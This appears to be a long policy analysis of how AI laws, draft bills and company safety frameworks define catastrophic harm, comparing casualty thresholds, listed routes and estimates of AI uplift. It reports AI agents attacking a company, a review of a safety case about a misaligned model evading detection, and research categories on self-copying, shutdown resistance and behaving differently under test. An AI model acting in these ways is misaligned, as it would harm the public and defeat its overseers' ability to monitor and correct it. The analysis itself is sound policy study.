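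Because the bill adds cyber weapons, it probably covers a $2 billion cyberattack directed by a person, which SB 53 does not cover. This is uncertain because the bill does not define "cyber weapon." The term could mean any software used in an attack, which would make the clause very broad, or only something comparable to the other weapons listed, which would exclude many costly attacks.

The definition also matters more in the federal bill. Government-licensed independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison would exclude harm through any route that isn't on the list. If a model made vehicle attacks more common, an assessor applying the definition would count all of the model's benefits but not the resulting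 deaths.

Reporting would be stricter than in California because any loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could also raise the levels of computing power, revenue and spending at which companies come under the law. As in California, the provision on updating thresholds does not mention the fifty-person threshold or the list of routes.

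Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed a narrower list. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's but concentrates developers' duties on four "enumerated" risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate or amplify the other three. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. To be included, a harm must be severe, difficult to reverse and plausibly enabled by advanced AI in the near term, and Anthropic expects that the set of risks may need adjusting. The company therefore presents the list as a judgement about priorities and does not claim that these are the only routes to mass harm.

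Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, dated 29 September 2026. Politico reported on 16 October that the company was showing it to members of Congress. According to the Reuters account of that report in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

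The table applies each text to the four incidents, with the cyberattack divided into two versions.

| Invented incident | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person uses a model's advice in a vehicle attack, 80 deaths | No | No | No | No |
| Unsupervised agent deliberately kills 80 people | No, too few people | Yes | Yes | Only if it evaded control |
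| Chemical attack with a model's expert help, 60 deaths | No, too few people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person directs a cyberattack, $2 billion | Yes | No | Probably | Probably |
| Unsupervised agent carries out a cyberattack, $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last three columns use the same two numbers but differ in three of the five rows. A statement that a model poses no catastrophic risk "at the fifty-person threshold" is therefore incomplete without the accompanying list of routes.

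### Calvin's criticism and Cimino's reply

The draft met strong opposition from people who had worked on earlier AI safety laws. Mowshowitz collects many of the reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin wrote that the government's power to restrict a model "has to meet an absurdly high bar". Besides meeting the threshold of fifty deaths or $1 billion, the agency would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought the draft would leave people less protected than existing law because it would stop states from suspending models themselves.

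Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, objected to the list as well as the procedure. He found the draft weaker than some state laws in several ways, including the types of risk it covers. The chemical attack in the table is an example. Charlie Bullock, of LawAI, was more favourable and called the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also thought limiting the emergency power might be justified, because a president could abuse it against a company he disliked.

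*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the critics. Cimino wrote that the risk threshold came directly from California law and did not restrict the government's other powers or relieve companies of liability. He added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

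Cimino explains where the number came from but gives little reason to use it in Anthropic's draft. In California, the threshold determines which risks a company has to describe and manage, while in the draft it determines when the government may stop a model. A mistake in California's threshold might mean unnecessary paperwork or a missing chapter in a safety framework. In the draft, a threshold that is too high could leave officials unable to act before people die, and one that is too low could let them close down a useful product over a minor danger. There is no obvious reason why the same number should be right for both. Cimino also doesn't defend the draft's list, which is shorter than California's.

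Mowshowitz regards the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. He thinks complaints that they are too high were always valid, and that incidents such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face now make the case easier to argue. His account of how the figure of fifty came about seems right. A negotiated number can still be useful, as speed limits are, but it isn't evidence of how many routes to mass harm exist.

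*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic had said it would change the draft. The original text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep more protective state laws, but *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

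That change could matter more for the list of routes than a small adjustment to the casualty threshold. If a federal law replaced state laws, its definition would determine which dangers developers across the country had to consider. If it set only a minimum, a state could also require developers to plan for chemical weapons, attacks directed by people, or incidents with ten deaths.

Congress is unlikely to settle the matter quickly. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

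The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a 2 December debate in Washington. One speaker, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce a state bill on safety protocols and incident reports. He objected to a federal proposal to restrict state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". His objection applies especially to a closed list of routes to mass harm, because a state could not add a newly discovered route until the three years ended.

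### A European list without a number

The European Union names specific risks and also requires developers to look for others. In July 2025 the European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to follow to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

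Developers must then search for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decide which of them are "systemic". Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Neither the act's definition nor the code's gives a number of deaths. Under the code, developers instead consider features such as how fast the harm would happen, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it might set off other harms. A developer could therefore count the slow, accumulating catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes as a systemic risk.

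Three of the four incidents fall fairly clearly under the named risks. The cyberattack is included regardless of who directs it, and the chemical attack is included whether it kills six people or sixty. The vehicle attack is not named, so the developer would have to decide whether the risk was systemic. If a much weaker model could have given the same advice, the risk would not be specific to the most capable models, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. An open list can also exclude ordinary attacks, but the developer has to give a reason based on the facts.

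Developers set their own levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable. Without a common casualty figure, two companies could examine the same danger and disagree about whether it was severe enough to matter. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had the same difficulty. California's definition avoids this problem by setting a threshold of fifty casualties, but its closed list of routes does not require developers to look for any that legislators missed.

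A company that operates in both Europe and California can use a single document. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, shows what an imaginary developer might write. It draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on SB 53, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with either. The company can search for risks once, using the broader European duty, but it has to check separately which of those risks meet California's definition.

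## Thresholds and route lists in AI companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 responds to both the Californian and European rules. It sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI also keeps an older framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, which guides its decisions about which models to release and has a much higher threshold. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

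OpenAI deliberately keeps both its Preparedness Framework and its governance framework. When it announced the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including through internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The governance framework applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties, and OpenAI notes there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

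### Two numbers in one company

Even if "thousands" is read as one thousand, the governance framework's threshold is twenty times lower for people and at least a hundred times lower for money. One casualty corresponds to about $100 million in the older figures, taken at the low end of their ranges, and one death corresponds to $20 million in the newer ones. Financial damage therefore counts for roughly five times as much, relative to people, in the newer document.

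OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address many smaller harms. This is a reason for a high threshold, but not for choosing thousands of people. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, used the same figure of hundreds of billions of dollars but referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Anthropic had already given thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars as examples of catastrophe in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

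The newer definition has a lower threshold, but the older one is broader in one respect because it does not require a single incident. A long series of small attacks could together meet the older definition, even if none of them would meet the newer one. Counting them together seems consistent with OpenAI's approach, because OpenAI describes more frequent biological and chemical attacks as one of the dangers.

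The governance framework's figure also covers only deaths, whereas SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries. The figure is probably a loose summary, since OpenAI also says the risks it covers include catastrophic risks as California defines them. The law applies whatever the company writes. But the 1995 Tokyo attack comes near fifty only if serious injuries count, so a tester who took the number from the framework could dismiss a similar incident without checking whether California would count it.

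### What the lower number adds to the list

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands dead or gravely injured | More than 50 dead in a single incident |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion in a single incident |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Included |
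| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Included |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Spread over several categories | Included |
| Manipulation | Left out | Included |
| Vehicles, firearms, fire, explosives | No category | No category |

OpenAI cut its casualty threshold from thousands of people to fifty, but its governance framework has no category for vehicles, firearms, fire or explosives. If OpenAI had derived its list of routes from the threshold, the cut should have added all four. The main additions are manipulation and a single heading for loss of control, which the older framework had divided between self-improvement and several research categories.

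Legal requirements explain the additions better than the casualty threshold does, and the threshold could not have produced the list. The four headings of the governance framework are the four risks that developers must always assess under the European code. OpenAI's description of loss of control includes the four crimes named in SB 53. OpenAI says it chose the categories through its own assessment, drawing on internal research, outside experts and legal requirements, so the laws may not be the only influence.

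The comparison supports no further conclusions. OpenAI may accept that a truck can kill fifty people and still think that a model adds little to what the driver could do alone. One of its criteria for the older list is whether a harm would be new. OpenAI also has rules, separate from both frameworks, against helping with violence. And a conventional method can count as loss of control if an unsupervised agent uses it to commit an act that would be murder if a human did it.

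Persuasion was one of the four risk categories OpenAI tracked in 2023, but the company dropped it in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI argued that the framework was for risks that met its specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not. The high threshold therefore helped to justify removing the category. Manipulation returned thirteen months later in a document also meant to comply with European law, which sets no threshold for the number of deaths.

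Manipulation's return to the list has changed little in testing so far. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but it has set no capability levels for manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. The company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, which is plausible for influence campaigns that become visible only when many accounts act together. With this approach, however, clean test results before release provide no evidence about manipulation, one of the four listed routes.

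Severity is also only one of five conditions a capability must meet for OpenAI to track it on the older list. The other four are that somebody can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm, that tests can measure the capability, that the harm would be new, and that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement condition can exclude a dangerous route because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI acknowledges this by keeping a second list of research categories, which it describes as capabilities that might still contribute to severe harm. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to perform differently in safety tests than in use. The tracked list therefore covers only routes that OpenAI is ready to measure, and may omit other routes to thousands of deaths.

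### The same tests at both thresholds

The two frameworks use nearly the same capability criteria for biology and chemistry, although their casualty thresholds differ. In the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it gives meaningful help to a person with basic technical training in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It has "Critical" capability, the higher level, if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full laboratory work on a regulated or new biological threat by itself. The upper two of the governance framework's three tiers repeat those definitions almost word for word. Its top tier for cybersecurity also matches the older framework's Critical level.

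One explanation is that a capability doesn't correspond to a particular number of deaths. The same help might lead to an attack that kills nobody, sixty people or six thousand, depending on the attacker and luck. OpenAI describes the danger at its High level as more frequent attacks with known threats and gives no death toll, but it refers to millions of deaths at the Critical level. Past attacks of this kind have mostly killed far fewer than a thousand people, but most of the attackers lacked skill, and a model at the High level would provide some of it.

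A developer could therefore defend using one set of tests for both thresholds if the tests are strict enough for the lower one. It would have to make the argument separately for each category, because the lower number can change which dangers should take priority. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biological results to set the level for the whole category. This makes sense if the concern is millions of deaths. But a chemical attack can reach a threshold of fifty, and START's data contain far more chemical attacks than biological ones. A model could do badly on biology and still give useful help with chemistry. OpenAI nevertheless keeps the same priority in the governance framework, for the same reason.

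### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework, but it appears not to have released a new version by the end of November 2026. The plan dates from 18 August, a month after the company discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building.

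The announcement itself, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is milder and says the company will "evolve" the framework. The changes it describes concern how OpenAI monitors models during training, makes them behave as intended and limits what they can access. It doesn't mention the definition of severe harm or any new category of misuse, so a revision along those lines could leave the casualty threshold unchanged.

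Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing framework. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, it rated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in any category. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not promised to do so, and it did tighten its safeguards in the meantime, but Astra reached Critical before the updated framework came out.

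OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says the company is working on a framework for safety cases during training, when a model may already be able to cause harm. The posts listed on the company's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, sets out a safety review at each stage from research to public release. It focuses more on whether combined protections are sufficient for a model's abilities than on any list of harms.

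The company has also proposed a threshold that doesn't require a list of routes. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay of 30 November in which OpenAI suggests that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive levels of general ability. The essay favours measuring ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a limit would apply to every route at once, including those that nobody has thought of. It would do less about easy routes, since a model well below the first limit could still help someone plan a simple attack. The criteria for passing that first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, so they might not include a number of deaths.

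### Other companies' numbers

Most other large developers describe severe harm in words or by example. For its higher level of chemical and biological danger, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a February 2026 rewrite, refers to weapons that could do damage far beyond past catastrophes such as Covid-19, which implies a toll of well over ten million. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a legislative proposal from June 2026, follows California's threshold of fifty. Anthropic has thus endorsed two levels of severity whose death tolls differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, though they serve different purposes.

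Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to harm at "severe scale" but doesn't specify a number of deaths. Meta's Frontier AI Framework describes catastrophic outcomes as large, devastating and possibly irreversible, and OpenAI says its five conditions drew partly on Meta's. xAI's Risk Management Framework sets limits on test results. For example, xAI's model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests.

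| Company | Document | How it expresses the threshold | Main categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, February 2026 | Comparison with Covid-19 at the higher chemical and biological level | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Anthropic | Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | In line with SB 53, so more than 50 dead or seriously injured | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research |
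| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | "Severe scale", with no number | Misuse, machine-learning research, misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Description in words, with no number | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Limits on test results | Malicious use, loss of control |

Companies revise these documents often, so the entries from 2025 may be out of date. The lack of a number matters less than it did, because since January 2026 every developer large enough to fall under SB 53 has had to publish a framework that covers risks at California's threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for that purpose. The law does not, however, require a company to use that threshold when deciding which models to release.

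The table's last column is hard to compare across companies. Meta names two fields of misuse, while xAI's "malicious use" could include almost any crime. Google DeepMind's "misuse" covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Meta's list is narrow enough to test in full, but it clearly omits some routes to mass harm. The broader headings omit fewer routes, but testers can't easily tell from them when to stop.

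*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which criticised OpenAI for not attaching probabilities to specific risks, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The study found that the gaps shared by nearly all the companies included a lack of quantitative risk tolerances, which concerns the threshold, and a failure to search systematically for unknown risks, which concerns the list of routes.

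A risk tolerance specifies how bad an outcome would be and how likely a company will allow it to be. OpenAI has published the severity twice, with different numbers, but has never published a probability. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it considers both the scale and the probability of harm when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Without a figure for probability, an outsider can't tell whether the company would accept a one in a hundred chance of fifty deaths or only a one in a million chance. Scores from 2025 don't cover the documents that companies have written since, but the governance framework doesn't supply the missing figure.

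### Reviewing a claim with no threshold

The central claim of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the six outside reviewers found neither a definition of severe harm nor a reason for leaving out lesser harms. In medicine or car manufacturing, the reviewers would have expected the developer to specify which injuries or outcomes it meant.

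Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* deliberately leaves the threshold for severe harm open, on the grounds that society should decide which harms are severe. It does count the permanent destruction of humanity as severe, and it excludes any harm that happens regularly, so a fatal crash by a self-driving car would not count.

Regularity is an awkward test of whether harm is severe. On Clauset and Woodard's curve, terrorist attacks with at least fifty deaths happened two or three times a year between 1968 and 2007, and those with at least a thousand happened about once in 25 years. The first rate might count as regular and the second probably doesn't, so the threshold would fall somewhere between fifty and a thousand deaths, but the test gives no way to determine where. Taken literally, it also implies that attacks with a thousand deaths would stop being severe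 if AI made them happen every year. Google DeepMind surely doesn't intend that, but a numerical threshold would have prevented the problem.

The reviewers replied that as long as society has no agreed definition, the company has to say what scale of harm its argument covers. They seem right. Like OpenAI, the company could have given a working figure without claiming to speak for society, and others could then have argued for a different one.

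The reviewers had to choose their own threshold before they could continue. They consulted New York's RAISE Act, which uses California's figure of fifty, and a scale from the United Kingdom's National Protective Security Authority, a government body that advises on physical and personnel security. The scale's "severe" level means 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in economic damage from a single incident. The reviewers settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or more than $1 billion. In their main text they give the deaths as a range, 100 to 1,000. A range suits a level on a scale but not a threshold, since an incident with 5,000 deaths is also severe.

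They do not explain why they chose the British figure for deaths over New York's. Another team could have chosen fifty deaths with equal justification, which would have made the attacks in Las Vegas, on Utøya and in Nice severe harms instead of lesser ones. Two careful reviews of the same safety case could therefore disagree just because they used different thresholds.

The number matters most for the reviewers' best objection. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it could avoid detection as well as the most skilled humans and had a basic understanding of its own situation. The reviewers answered with two accidents in which nobody hid anything. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million within 45 minutes because of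 a mistake in its new trading software. If ordinary errors can cause this much damage, a model with access to the right system may not need exceptional stealth.

Whether these examples refute the claim depends on the threshold. The CrowdStrike failure exceeds the reviewers' figure of $1 billion, but the Knight Capital loss is less than half of it. Neither comes near the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind, which elsewhere describes severe harm as significant harm to humanity, could reasonably answer that neither qualifies. An AI system might need great stealth to do much worse, since people would have more time to notice and intervene, or a single error in the wrong place might be enough. Discussing stealth cannot settle the disagreement while the reviewers and the company may mean harms of different sizes.

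A missing threshold also leaves a reviewer unsure how strong the evidence should be. Safety engineers usually demand more proof when a failure could kill many people than when it would cause a minor inconvenience. The reviewers found no assessment of how much rigour the case needed, so they made their own, based on the severity of the harm, how widely the company might use the model and how easily people could stop it. They concluded that the case probably needed a high standard of rigour, especially if Google used the model across the company and not only in its AI laboratory.

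Google DeepMind's list of dangers was also incomplete. Its three categories (misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment) leave out plain mistakes and combinations of dangers, such as a person misusing a misaligned model. The reviewers thought that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment. The CrowdStrike failure makes this plausible if the threshold for severe harm is $1 billion in damage, but a threshold of a hundred deaths would need a different example, and OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties would need another.

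The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had published the safety case as research or had relied on it when releasing the model. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its structure and assumptions. That openness made the missing definition much easier to find.

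## Whether routes can be left out because AI adds little to them

A developer can accept that vehicles, firearms and fire have each killed more than fifty people at once and still leave them off its list. The attackers carried out those attacks without AI, so a model that helps with a similar attack may change very little. A list made on this basis covers only the routes to which AI adds something substantial. This defends a short list at a threshold of fifty better than any argument from physics, because it doesn't require denying that a truck can kill eighty people.

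A model's marginal contribution, which AI companies usually call uplift, is the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. Estimating uplift requires comparing what happens when attackers have the model with what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe both for the same attack.

### "Net new" harm and public information

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools and without advanced AI, at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker or at the same cost. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of this baseline for comparison. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its Frontier AI Framework, has almost the same criterion but gives no year.

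This criterion is broader than it looks because it refers to scale, attacker and cost. A vehicle attack that kills eighty people is not new, but it might count as new if the attacker could not have managed it alone. Meta's own list includes large-scale scams, which criminals already run, because AI could make them much cheaper or faster. So the criterion excludes vehicle attacks only if AI doesn't make them much cheaper, deadlier or easier for new people to carry out, and that factual claim needs evidence.

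The result can also depend on the baseline. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models adds one percentage point. Each model adds little compared with its predecessor, but together they raise the chance to 6%. OpenAI and Meta avoid missing such an increase by comparing a model with a world without advanced AI. The drawback is that this comparison attributes to a new model help that people can already get from older ones.

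California's SB 53 and the weapons clause of the FRONTIER Act both leave out publicly available help, probably because a developer prevents little harm by withholding an answer that a person can find in a library. This doesn't explain why SB 53 leaves out vehicle attacks by people, since it does so even when the help wasn't public.

Public information can still be hard to find, understand or use, so a model may help by selecting the relevant facts, explaining them and correcting mistakes. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, allows for this because its test is whether a model significantly enables non-experts "as compared to other baseline resources". It also says that information alone may not be enough, because an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials.

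### Calculating the added harm

If the number of attempts stays the same, the added harm is

*H* = *A* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*,

where *A* is the number of attempts, *p*₁ the chance of success with AI, *p*₀ the chance without it, and *D* the number of deaths per success. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Vehicle attack | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without AI | 60% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success with AI | 62% | 0.1% |
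| Deaths per success | 80 | 1,000,000 |
| Added deaths per attempt | 1.6 | 900 |
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1 |
| Added deaths in total | 1,600 | 900 |

AI adds far more deaths per attempt through the pathogen, but more deaths in total through vehicles. The total is higher for vehicles only when there are more than about 560 vehicle attempts per pathogen attempt, so an assessor who knows only the death tolls and the chances of success can't tell which route matters more.

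But a thousand attempts like these would be far outside the historical record. On Clauset and Woodard's curve, terrorists carried out about 2.6 attacks a year that killed at least fifty people. If 60% of attempts succeeded, there were about 4.3 attempts a year, and AI would add roughly seven deaths a year. One pathogen attempt every 130 years would add as many on average. With realistic numbers of attacks, the calculation favours the short list, provided the invented probabilities are roughly right.

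That result depends on counting deaths, whereas applying a casualty threshold means counting the incidents that exceed it. Leaving *D* out of the formula gives the number of extra incidents. At 4.3 attempts a year, AI would add about 0.09 vehicle attacks a year that kill more than fifty people. At one pathogen attempt a year, it would add 0.0009 pandemics a year, about a hundredth as many. An assessor who cared only about the number of incidents above the threshold would worry about vehicles first.

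Developers also need to specify whether uplift means a ratio or a difference. AI makes the pathogen attack ten times as likely to succeed and the vehicle attack only 3% more likely. But it raises the vehicle attack's chance of success by two percentage points and the pathogen attack's by less than a tenth of a point.

The 60% baseline also favours the defence. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), the police agency's annual report on terrorism in the European Union, finds that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods. An attack that is simple to carry out can still be very unlikely to kill fifty people. If the chance of killing eighty were 2% without AI and 4% with it, AI would still add 1.6 deaths per attempt on average, but it would double the number of attacks that kill eighty.

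A high baseline does limit what AI can add. If 60% of attempts already succeed and each success kills eighty people, even perfect advice can add no more than 32 deaths per attempt. The limit holds only while the toll stays at eighty, and it doesn't restrict how many people try. A fuller formula allows both to change:

*H* = *A*₁*p*₁*D*₁ − *A*₀*p*₀*D*₀,

where the subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. If AI increased the number of vehicle attempts from 1,000 to 1,050 and changed nothing else, it would add 2,400 deaths, more than the 1,600 in the table. A model could have this effect by encouraging people who were undecided, and a test of its technical knowledge would not reveal it. The added harm could also be negative, if models talked people out of violence or developers warned the police in time.

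### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Biological weapons are on nearly every developer's list, but the largest public experiment found that AI added much less to that route than experts had predicted. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence.

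Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over it.

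Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, but one more success would have made the rates almost equal. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

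AI users also tended to get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis devised after the trial, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction to more than a doubling.

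The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its designers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate group of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a single project. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

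The models may have helped so little because practical skill is a bottleneck. People in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because watching a technique teaches more than reading about it. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

Small gains might also accumulate over a longer project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of seven independent stages, the whole project would be about ten times as likely to succeed, which is the increase assumed in the table. The trial does not show that this happens. For the three core tasks together, the pooled analysis gave a factor of only about 1.3. A trial of this size also could not measure the table's probabilities directly, because distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% would take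 roughly ten thousand people in each group.

The result weakens the argument for leaving out vehicles because AI adds little to them. If developers dropped every route on which no trial had found a clear effect, they would have to drop biology too. They have good reason to keep it, because one success might kill a million people, so even a tiny increase in probability matters. But that reason is based on the number of deaths, not on how much AI helps. Leaving out vehicles therefore also depends on treating eighty deaths as comparatively few, although they count as a catastrophe under a threshold of fifty.

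### AI use in conventional attacks

There is plenty of evidence that people who carry out attacks with guns, vehicles and explosives use AI, but very little about whether it made a difference. The German broadcaster DW reports that extremist groups had used AI mainly for propaganda, but that its use in planning and preparing attacks rose notably in 2025. DW mentions cases in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria.

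A British public inquiry, set up after a man murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, has heard about more such cases. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news aggregator's account of the evidence, reports that attackers used AI in more than thirty cases that together caused over seventy deaths. That averages little more than two deaths per case, so nearly all of them must have been far below a threshold of fifty.

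These deaths occurred in attacks where somebody used AI, whether or not AI added to the toll. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the inquiry that the number of cases was unsurprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. That is a fair point, because if a third of adults use chatbots, roughly a third of attackers will probably have used one too, even if it made no difference to any attack.

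Court records give more detail but leave the same gap. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. *Florida suspects ChatGPT had a hand in the deadly FSU shooting*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that the evidence in the murder case includes more than 200 ChatGPT messages. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, announces an inquiry into whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility and quotes Uthmeier as saying that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person.

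In PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, OpenAI replies that the chatbot gave factual answers widely available from public sources. This applies the marginal-contribution argument to a single attack. OpenAI may well be right that the information was public, but the messages cannot show what the gunman would have done without a chatbot. Knowing that wouldn't necessarily settle the legal case either, because a person who helps a killer can share the guilt even if the killer would have succeeded alone.

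OpenAI might have been able to prevent the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in early 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that the attacker, who killed eight people and injured 27, had used ChatGPT for planning. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's account in June 2025 after repeated questions about gun violence, but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. Nobody would have noticed those questions if the attacker had researched them in a library. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI referred more than 200 cases of apparent attack planning to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. If some of those referrals stopped attacks, the harm they prevented should be subtracted from whatever harm the model added elsewhere.

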